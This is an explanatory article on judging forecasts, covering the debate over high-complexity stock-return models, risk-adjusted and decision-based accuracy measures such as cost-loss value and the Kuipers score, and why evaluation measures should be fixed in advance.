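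Infinitely many sets of 12,000 coefficients fit 12 observations perfectly. In its simplest form, the method uses the set with the smallest sum of squares. Kelly (2025) explains in the slides for *The Virtue of Complexity* that adding features can help because it widens the choice of perfect fits, which lowers the smallest available sum of squares and makes the forecasts vary less. In theory, the expected profit from trading in proportion to the forecasts keeps rising as features are added, even when the forecasts are so large that out-of-sample R² is negative.

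On data from 1926 to 2020, the strategy had an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.4, and its alpha relative to holding the market was 2.9 standard errors from zero. Kelly, who also works for the investment firm AQR, reports the same pattern for foreign shares, bonds, commodities and currencies.

In *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, Nagel (2025) argues that the 12-month model learns almost nothing useful from its data. When features outnumber observations, the forecast is a weighted average of the returns in the training data, here the last 12 months. Months whose variables most resemble today's get the most weight. Dividend yields and interest rates change slowly, so these are usually the most recent months. The model therefore follows momentum, buying after the market has risen. When the variables fluctuate more, past months look less like today, and the model takes smaller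 positions.

Nagel reproduced this behaviour with a formula that has no coefficients to estimate. It averages the last 12 returns, giving steadily less weight to older ones, and divides by the recent variance of the 15 variables. The table shows each strategy's alpha relative to the market in standard errors and as an information ratio, which is alpha divided by the standard deviation of the returns the market doesn't explain.

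| Strategy | Alpha, in standard errors | Annual information ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 features | 2.4 | 0.26 |
| Simple formula | 3.7 | 0.39 |

Once Nagel accounted for the simple strategy as well as the market, the large model's alpha fell by about two-thirds and was no longer significant. Both strategies made almost all their gains before the 1970s.

Two experiments support this explanation. In one, Nagel altered the market's returns so that they tended to reverse. A model that learned from the data should have stopped trading on momentum, but the large model continued, and its alpha turned negative. In the other, Nagel randomly flipped the signs of the monthly shocks to the 15 variables. This removed much of their predictive information but preserved how slowly they changed and when they were volatile. The model did almost as well as before, with an information ratio of 0.23.

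Other critics objected to how Kelly and colleagues measured performance. As Nagel recounts, they averaged Sharpe ratios over 1,000 random sets of features, and Berk pointed out in 2023 that no investor could have earned that average. When Buncic averaged the forecasts before measuring performance, the advantage of larger models disappeared. Kelly and Malamud replied that averaging many small models in effect creates a large one. They also ran a placebo test with artificial variables, on which the strategy failed. Nagel considers that unsurprising, because the artificial variables had constant volatility and so lacked the pattern that made the model trade less at certain times. In a November 2025 version of their reply, *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Malamud and Kelly (2025) maintain that the challenges have "little bearing" on their theory or empirical findings.

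Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, attribute the gains to how Kelly and colleagues set up the regression. It had no intercept, the constant that normally captures the average return. Because the features did not average zero, they could act as the missing constant, and the forecasts partly followed the average return of the training months. When Guo and colleagues centred the features on zero, the forecasting power disappeared. When they included an intercept, even the best version of the model had no lower squared error than forecasting the historical average.

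They also showed that, once features outnumber observations, adding more features reduces the error even if they contain no information about returns. A falling error as the model grows therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned anything. Their explanation is compatible with Nagel's, since the average return over the last 12 months is a simple momentum signal.

Nagel's reversal experiment is the strongest evidence in the dispute because it changes the pattern to be learned while keeping the method the same. It makes the historical Sharpe ratio poor evidence for the theory that large models can outperform small ones. About 90 years of returns show that the strategy beat the market, but not that it did so by learning patterns in the returns. The experiment doesn't refute the theory itself, and Nagel accepts that large models may do better with enough data.

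Work on sparse models, which use only a few of the available predictors, concerns the different task of choosing among many individual shares. Afsharhajari and Li (2026), in *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity*, generated 432 million candidate factors, which are portfolios built from nonlinear combinations of company characteristics. Their method selected at most 180 of them from 180 months of data. The resulting portfolio's annual Sharpe ratio was 3.59, compared with 3.53 for a dense model that spread its weights across all the candidates, though the dense model did better when there were fewer candidates.

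The difference of 0.06 is small, since a Sharpe ratio of this size has a standard error of about 0.2 even with 40 years of independent monthly returns. The two portfolios probably move together, though, which would make the comparison more precise. The result suggests that a very large search can be useful even if the final model is small. It doesn't justify the 12-month market model, because many companies observed over 15 years provide far more data than one index over a single year.

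### Trading measures without any trades

For forecasts of things nobody trades, such as unemployment, Philippe Goulet Coulombe's *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* applies investors' measures to the gain over a benchmark in each period:

rₜ = benchmark's loss in period t − model's loss in period t

The loss can be squared error or any other penalty. Besides the Sharpe ratio of r, two other ratios summarise how reliable the gains are:

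- Omega ratio = sum of the positive r's / sum of the negative r's, ignoring the minus sign
- Sortino ratio = average of r / √(average of the squared negative r's, with positive ones counted as zero)

The Sharpe ratio penalises a model for unusually large gains as well as for losses, whereas the denominators of the Omega and Sortino ratios include only losses.

For Cautious, with squared error as the loss and a no-change forecast as the benchmark, the eight values of r are +1.75, −1.25, −1.25, +1.75, +5, +5, −1.25 and −1.25. Their average is 1.06 and their standard deviation, with a divisor of seven, is 2.76, so the Sharpe ratio is 0.38. The gains add up to 13.5 and the losses to 5, so the Omega ratio is 2.7.

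The Diebold-Mariano test, a standard test of whether two forecasts have the same expected loss, uses the same series:

DM = average of r / √(V/T)

Here T is the number of periods and V is the long-run variance, which is the variance of r plus twice its covariances with its own earlier values. If the loss differences are serially uncorrelated, those covariances are zero and

DM = √T × Sharpe ratio

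For Cautious this gives √8 × 0.38, or 1.09, well short of the roughly 2 needed for significance. The same formula gives the 16 years for an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5, since √16 × 0.5 = 2. Forecasts several periods ahead tend to have runs of similar errors, which increase V and so bring the test statistic closer to zero than this formula gives.

Goulet Coulombe also proposes an Edge Ratio, which compares a model with its best rival in each period. It divides the total margin by which the model beats that rival by the total margin by which it trails, then multiplies by the number of rivals. If all the models are equally informative, the ratio is about one. Among the four invented forecasts, Small-moves has an Edge Ratio of 1.44. Cautious has the lowest RMSE but an Edge Ratio of zero, because Small-moves is closer in six periods and Bold is equally close in the other two. The ratio identifies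 forecasts that add something the others lack, but it can change whenever a model is added or removed.

Goulet Coulombe applied these measures to forecasts of the US economy from 2007 to 2019. Models with similar average gains could differ greatly in risk, as these forecasts of unemployment four quarters ahead show:

| Model | Average gain over the benchmark | Sortino ratio |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, pre-trained on synthetic data | 48% | 6.1 |
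| Random forest, an average of many decision trees | 20% | 4.8 |
| Neural network | 18% | 0.5 |

The neural network's average gain was almost as large as the random forest's, but its losses were much worse. For economic growth one quarter ahead, neural networks had a larger average gain than the Survey of Professional Forecasters but a lower Sortino ratio, 1.09 against 1.80. The survey's Edge Ratio was 0.08 at that horizon and 1.10 four quarters ahead, which suggests that the professionals' judgement adds most to longer forecasts.

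Some of the other results need more caution. A neural network designed by Goulet Coulombe stood out in forecasting inflation and kept its advantage after 2021, when most machine-learning models failed. But the period after the pandemic covers only 13 to 17 quarters, too few to estimate the ratio precisely.

Adjusting for risk doesn't always change the ranking. In the M4 forecasting competition, the methods with the best average accuracy on the 48,000 monthly series generally also had the best risk-adjusted scores. Goulet Coulombe's explanation is that a method that does well on so many different series is unlikely to fail badly on any one of them.

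## Which measures should a forecast be judged by?

The choice of measure should depend on the decision the forecast will inform. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Forecast Evaluation*, Granger and Pesaran (1996) proposed judging forecasts by their average realised value to the decision maker. Their 2000 follow-up, *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy*, illustrates the idea with a two-state, two-action problem in which someone must decide whether to protect against a harmful event that may or may not happen. Meteorologists had long used this approach, but textbooks on economic forecasting hardly mentioned it.

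### Protect or take the risk?

Suppose a stallholder can cover a market stall at a cost of 2, and rain on an uncovered stall does 10 worth of damage. Covering it costs 2 whatever the weather. Leaving it uncovered costs, on average, 10 times the probability of rain. If that probability is 30%, the expected damage is 3 and the stallholder should cover the stall. If it is 10%, the expected damage is 1 and taking the risk is cheaper. The two choices cost the same at 20%, so with cost C and loss L the rule is

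protect if the probability of harm is greater than C/L

This assumes that the stallholder cares only about the long-run average cost and that the probabilities are reliable, meaning that it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. If it rains on only 20% of the days given a 35% chance, the stallholder should wait for a forecast of 35%.

Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, measures what a forecast is worth to such a user as

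V = (E_base − E_forecast) / (E_base − E_perfect)

Here E_forecast is the average expense of someone who follows the forecast, and E_perfect is the expense with perfect foresight. E_base is the expense of someone who has no forecast and either always protects or never protects, whichever is cheaper.

JWGFVR's invented year of rain forecasts had 105 rainy days and 260 dry ones. The forecasters predicted rain on 120 days and were right on 82 of them, so they missed 23 rainy days and gave 38 false alarms. A stallholder who followed them would have spent 120 × 2 on covers and lost 23 × 10 to rain, a total of 470. The table shows the totals for different costs of protection, with the loss always 10:

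| Cost of protecting | Always protect | Never protect | Follow the forecast | Perfect foresight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 182.5 | 1,050 | 290 | 52.5 | −0.83 |
| 1 | 365 | 1,050 | 350 | 105 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 730 | 1,050 | 470 | 210 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1,095 | 1,050 | 590 | 315 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 1,825 | 1,050 | 830 | 525 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 2,555 | 1,050 | 1,070 | 735 | −0.06 |

The same forecasts help some users a lot and leave others worse off than if they had ignored them. They help anyone whose cost-loss ratio is between 0.09 and 0.68. It rained on 9% of the days with a dry forecast and 68% of the days with a rain forecast, so someone with a ratio below 0.09 should always protect and someone with a ratio above 0.68 never should.

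A probability forecast can serve more people because each can act at a different probability threshold. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a single forecast of unusually high temperatures one day ahead had value for cost-loss ratios from 0.06 to 0.56, while an ensemble had value for ratios from 0.01 to 0.71.

Published values can be too optimistic. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a study of extreme-rain forecasts up to six hours ahead, tries every available probability threshold for each cost-loss ratio and reports the highest value. A user has to choose the threshold before the rain falls, so the reported value is an upper limit unless the probabilities are reliable.

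### When value follows the Kuipers score

The Kuipers score is the share of events that the forecasters predicted minus the share of non-events for which they gave a false alarm. For the rain forecasts it is 82/105 − 38/260, or 0.63.

Richardson shows that this is also the highest value the forecasts have for any user, reached when the user's cost-loss ratio equals the base rate of the event, here 0.29. For that user, missing every rainy day would add the same cost as a false alarm on every dry day, so it makes sense to weight the two shares equally.

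For other users, the Kuipers score can rank the worse forecaster higher. Suppose a second forecaster predicts 100 of the 105 rainy days but gives 90 false alarms. Its Kuipers score is slightly lower than the first forecaster's, at 0.61. But the stallholder who pays 2 for protection would spend 430 following the second forecaster and 470 following the first. If protection costs 1, the totals are 240 and 350. The second forecaster saves the stallholder money because, when protection is cheap, a miss costs much more than a false alarm.

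Low ratios seem to be common in practice. Richardson cites estimates of 0.03 for protecting drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads.

In finance terms, the Kuipers score is the Henriksson-Merton sum minus one. A forecast of "always up" therefore scores zero, and the forecaster who was right 66% of the time in a market that rose 70% of the time scores 0.10. Multiplying the score by twice the base rate and by one minus the base rate gives P − P*, the gap that the Pesaran-Timmermann test examines. The score therefore measures directional skill well, but it measures a forecast's value only for someone with one particular balance of costs.

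A forecast can also have a clearly lower RMSE than a benchmark but no more economic value. *Assessing the Economic Value of Probabilistic Forecasts* (McDonald, Thamotheram and colleagues, 2016) applied the cost-loss rule to central banks that warn the public when inflation is likely to exceed its target. A warning has a cost because firms and households adjust to it, but unexpected inflation does more harm than expected inflation. The paper studied the Bank of England's published forecasts and a set of model forecasts for New Zealand. Both easily beat a simple benchmark on RMSE, but their economic advantage over it ranged from zero to just over 60%, depending on the cost-loss ratio.

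### Matching the measure to the use

The table suggests a main measure for five common uses, and a companion that can reveal a failure the main one misses.

| Use | Main measure | Companion | Failure the companion catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning quantities | RMSE if the plan needs the mean, or the quantile score if shortages and surpluses have different costs | Average error | Small errors in the same direction that add up over many periods |
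| Ranking options | Rank correlation across the options in each period | Average outcome of the top choices | A good order overall with poor choices at the top |
| Calling direction | Kuipers score | Size-weighted hit rate | Right on small moves and wrong on large ones |
| Sizing positions | Return after costs under the rule actually used, with its standard error | Slope from regressing outcomes on forecasts | Forecasts that are too large and lead to excessive risk |
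| Warning of extremes | Value at the user's cost-loss ratio | The same value for a more extreme event | Warnings that work for ordinary events and fail for the worst ones |

The quantile score in the first row follows from the cost-loss problem when the planner can buy any amount of protection. Suppose each unit of stock costs 2 (C) and each unit of unmet demand costs 10 (L). Each surplus unit then wastes 2, and each missing unit costs 8 more than stocking it would have. Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs (2015), in *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value*, show that the best amount to stock is the 1 − C/L quantile, which here is the level that demand has an 80% chance of staying below. If demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, stocking the mean of 50 costs an average of 125 more than perfect foresight, while stocking 80 costs an average of 80 more. The quantile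 score is the average of these penalties divided by L, so it is a consistent scoring function for the quantile this planner needs.

A separate measure for extremes matters because forecasts often lose skill as events become rarer. *Beyond Mean Solar Wind Conditions* (2026) forecasts the AE index, a measure of magnetic disturbance in the regions where auroras occur. As the warning threshold rose from 800 to 1,200 nanotesla, the basic model became less valuable, and fewer users could benefit from it. A version that also used solar wind turbulence data stayed useful up to about the same cost-loss ratio (the cost of protecting against an event divided by the loss this would prevent) at every threshold.

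Because of how positions are sized, better forecasts can lead to worse trading results. *Lost in Translation* (Salcher, Stöckl and Hanke, 2024) tests forecasts of controlled quality, made by mixing a rolling average of past returns with up to 10% of the actual future return. Strategies that timed the whole US stock market earned better Sharpe ratios as the forecasts improved. For portfolios optimised across 30 industries, the monthly Sharpe ratio rose to 0.087 when the mixture contained 2% of the future return, but was only 0.046 at 10%.

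Salcher and colleagues trace the decline to extreme portfolio weights. Their formula divides the weights by their sum so that they add up to one, but that sum can be close to zero when some forecasts are positive and others negative. The decline therefore probably has more to do with this sizing rule than with the value of better forecasts. An investor with a limit on position sizes might not have seen it.

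### What to do when the measures disagree

Working through the following steps in order usually shows why two measures disagree:

1. Compare each forecast with the right baseline, such as no change for prices or the seasonal average for temperatures.
2. Split the squared error into bias, wrong scale and missing association.
3. Recalibrate on earlier data and score the result on later data.
4. Check the direction calls against the base rate.
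5. Work out what the forecasts are worth in the intended use, including costs and a margin of error.

In the first step, only Cautious beats the no-change forecast on RMSE over the eight periods. In the second, the main source of error is bias for Shifted, wrong scale for Bold and weak association for Small-moves. The table gives the results of the remaining steps for periods 5 to 8, after the forecasts are recalibrated on periods 1 to 4. The trader holds one unit at a time and pays half a point for each unit bought or sold.

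| Forecast | RMSE | Directions right (of 4) | Return after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Bold | 1.12 | 4 | 4 |
| Cautious | 1.77 | 2 | 1 |
| No change | 2.24 | no direction | 0 |
| Small-moves | 3.20 | 2 | −7 |

Most of the disagreement is gone. Someone who can recalibrate the forecasts should choose Shifted. Someone who has to plan with the published numbers should still choose Cautious, and a trader who follows the published signs should choose Bold.

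The margin of error is large, though. The base rate in these periods is 50%, so a forecaster who tossed a coin would get all four directions right one time in 16. With four such forecasters, there is a 23% chance that at least one would do so.

### One combined score or several measures?

A single score that combines several measures makes ranking simple. Zatri, Rziki and Zine-Dine (2026), in *A Hybrid Evaluation Metric for Time Series Forecasting*, propose

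α · RMSE/s_y + (1 − α)(1 − r)

where lower is better and α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on the size of the errors relative to correlation. They compared five forecasting methods on household electricity use, Netflix's share price and air temperature. The best method changed with α on all three:

| Data | Best at low α | Best at higher α |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | SARIMA (0 to 0.1) | XGBoost (0.2 to 1) |
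| Netflix | TimesNet (0) | PatchTST (0.1 to 1) |
| Temperature | XGBoost (0 to 0.2) | SARIMA (0.3 to 1) |

With equal weights, the difference between the top two methods was not statistically significant on any of the three.

The choice of α determines which of the four invented forecasters scores best. Shifted does when α is below 0.22, Bold when it is between 0.22 and 0.26, and Cautious when it is higher. Zatri and colleagues tried values of α in steps of 0.1, and Bold would not come first at any of them.

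They defend α as a statement of what the user wants and recommend reporting results for its full range. They also suggest that a user who knows the cost of errors could choose the α whose ranking of forecasts best matches the ranking by cost. But that user could rank the forecasts by cost directly, without α.

The score can also leave a forecaster unsure what to report. Over one long record, the best forecast is the mean given what the forecaster knows, which both minimises RMSE and maximises correlation. But Zatri and colleagues calculate the score over short windows, such as five trading days, and divide each window's RMSE by the standard deviation of the outcomes in that window. Errors in calm windows then count for much more. Suppose next week's price is equally likely to vary calmly around 100, with a standard deviation of 1, or wildly around 110, with a standard deviation of 10. The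 mean is 105, but the best constant forecast is about 100.1, even with all the weight on RMSE. The temperature results show the effect of this normalisation. Prophet had a lower RMSE than TimesNet (3.55°C against 4.06°C) but a higher normalised RMSE (2.60 against 2.45).

The Kling-Gupta efficiency, which combines bias, spread and correlation, has a similar problem, since nobody has identified which quantity a forecaster should report to score best on it. A combined score can be a reasonable tie-breaker in a contest that must have one winner. For most other purposes, a few separate measures are more useful because they show what is wrong with a forecast and whether the user can fix it. Richardson recommends a range of measures when little is known about the users.

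### Error measures built around a decision

Salcher, Stöckl and Hanke report in the *Journal of Forecasting* that measures based on squared error often have a weak or even negative correlation with the Sharpe ratios of the resulting portfolios. They derive a risk-adjusted error measure for several assets at once, which is still a single number but takes its weights from the investment decision. They show that RMSE is a special case of this measure under quite restrictive assumptions.

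Standard portfolio theory gives a sense of why. Take an investor who weighs expected return against variance and holds uncorrelated assets. The harm from misjudging an asset's expected return is proportional to

(error in the expected return)² / variance of the asset's return

If the assets are uncorrelated and their variances are equal, this measure ranks forecasts exactly as squared error does. If one asset is ten times as volatile as another, the same error does a hundred times as much harm on the less volatile one, because the investor takes a much bigger position in it. Correlation also matters. If two equally volatile shares have a correlation of 0.9, overestimating one by a point and underestimating the other by a point gives the same RMSE as overestimating both by a point, but does 19 times as much harm, because the investor bets heavily on the difference between them.

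In *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions*, Wright (2026) also accounts for trading costs and limits. Wright applies a fixed trading rule to each forecast of the range of possible returns and scores the forecast by the resulting loss after costs. Wright then recalibrates the probabilities, giving more weight to errors that would change the trade and make it expensive. The same error can therefore count much more when a trading limit is about to be reached than when the market is quiet.

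On stock index futures, this reduced the loss by more than 30% compared with uncalibrated forecasts, and a limit was binding on 5.1% of occasions, down from 16.0%. The Sharpe ratio improved from −3.62 to −2.29 during a falling market. Both versions lost money, so staying out of the market would have been better. Because the comparison is with uncalibrated forecasts, much of the gain may come from calibration itself rather than the choice of weights.

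Measures like these suit an organisation that uses its own forecasts for one well-defined purpose. They are less suitable for published forecasts, because users have different costs and limits, and a change in either means recalculating the scores. The risk-adjusted measure also requires estimates of the assets' variances and correlations, which have errors too.

### Why the measure has to come first

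Forecasters need to know the measure beforehand so that they can report the right quantity. Readers also need it to be fixed beforehand, because someone who chooses the measure afterwards can make almost any model win. Each of the four invented forecasters comes first on at least one measure, so a supporter of any of them could publish an accurate and respectable table with that forecaster at the top. Even Small-moves comes first on mean absolute error, with 1.25 against 1.63 for Cautious and 1.75 for no change.

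Each added measure gives a model more chances to beat a baseline by luck, because it can be applied at every horizon and in every test period. Five measures, four horizons and three test periods make 60 comparisons. At the 5% significance level, a model with no skill would pass about three of them on average, and its developer could make it look skilled by reporting only those.

Researchers can choose a measure years after the forecasts were made. According to Armstrong and Collopy, Arnold Zellner used RMSE in 1986 to call a Bayesian method the most accurate in the large forecasting competition of 1982. Zellner may not have searched for a favourable measure, but readers had no earlier commitment to a measure that they could check his claim against.

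An evaluator should fix the measure, the baseline, the test period and, for trading returns, the trading rule and costs before seeing any results. Wright's study follows such a plan. It separates the data for choosing a model from the data for scoring it and leaves gaps between them so information can't leak across. The evaluator can still report other measures if they are labeled as exploratory.

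If users' needs differ too much for one measure, an evaluator can commit to a family of measures. Barendse and Patton (2022) extend the Diebold-Mariano test to check whether one forecast beats another across a range of loss functions. This standard is demanding, so many comparisons will end without a winner. A forecast that passes is a safe choice for any user whose loss function belongs to that family.
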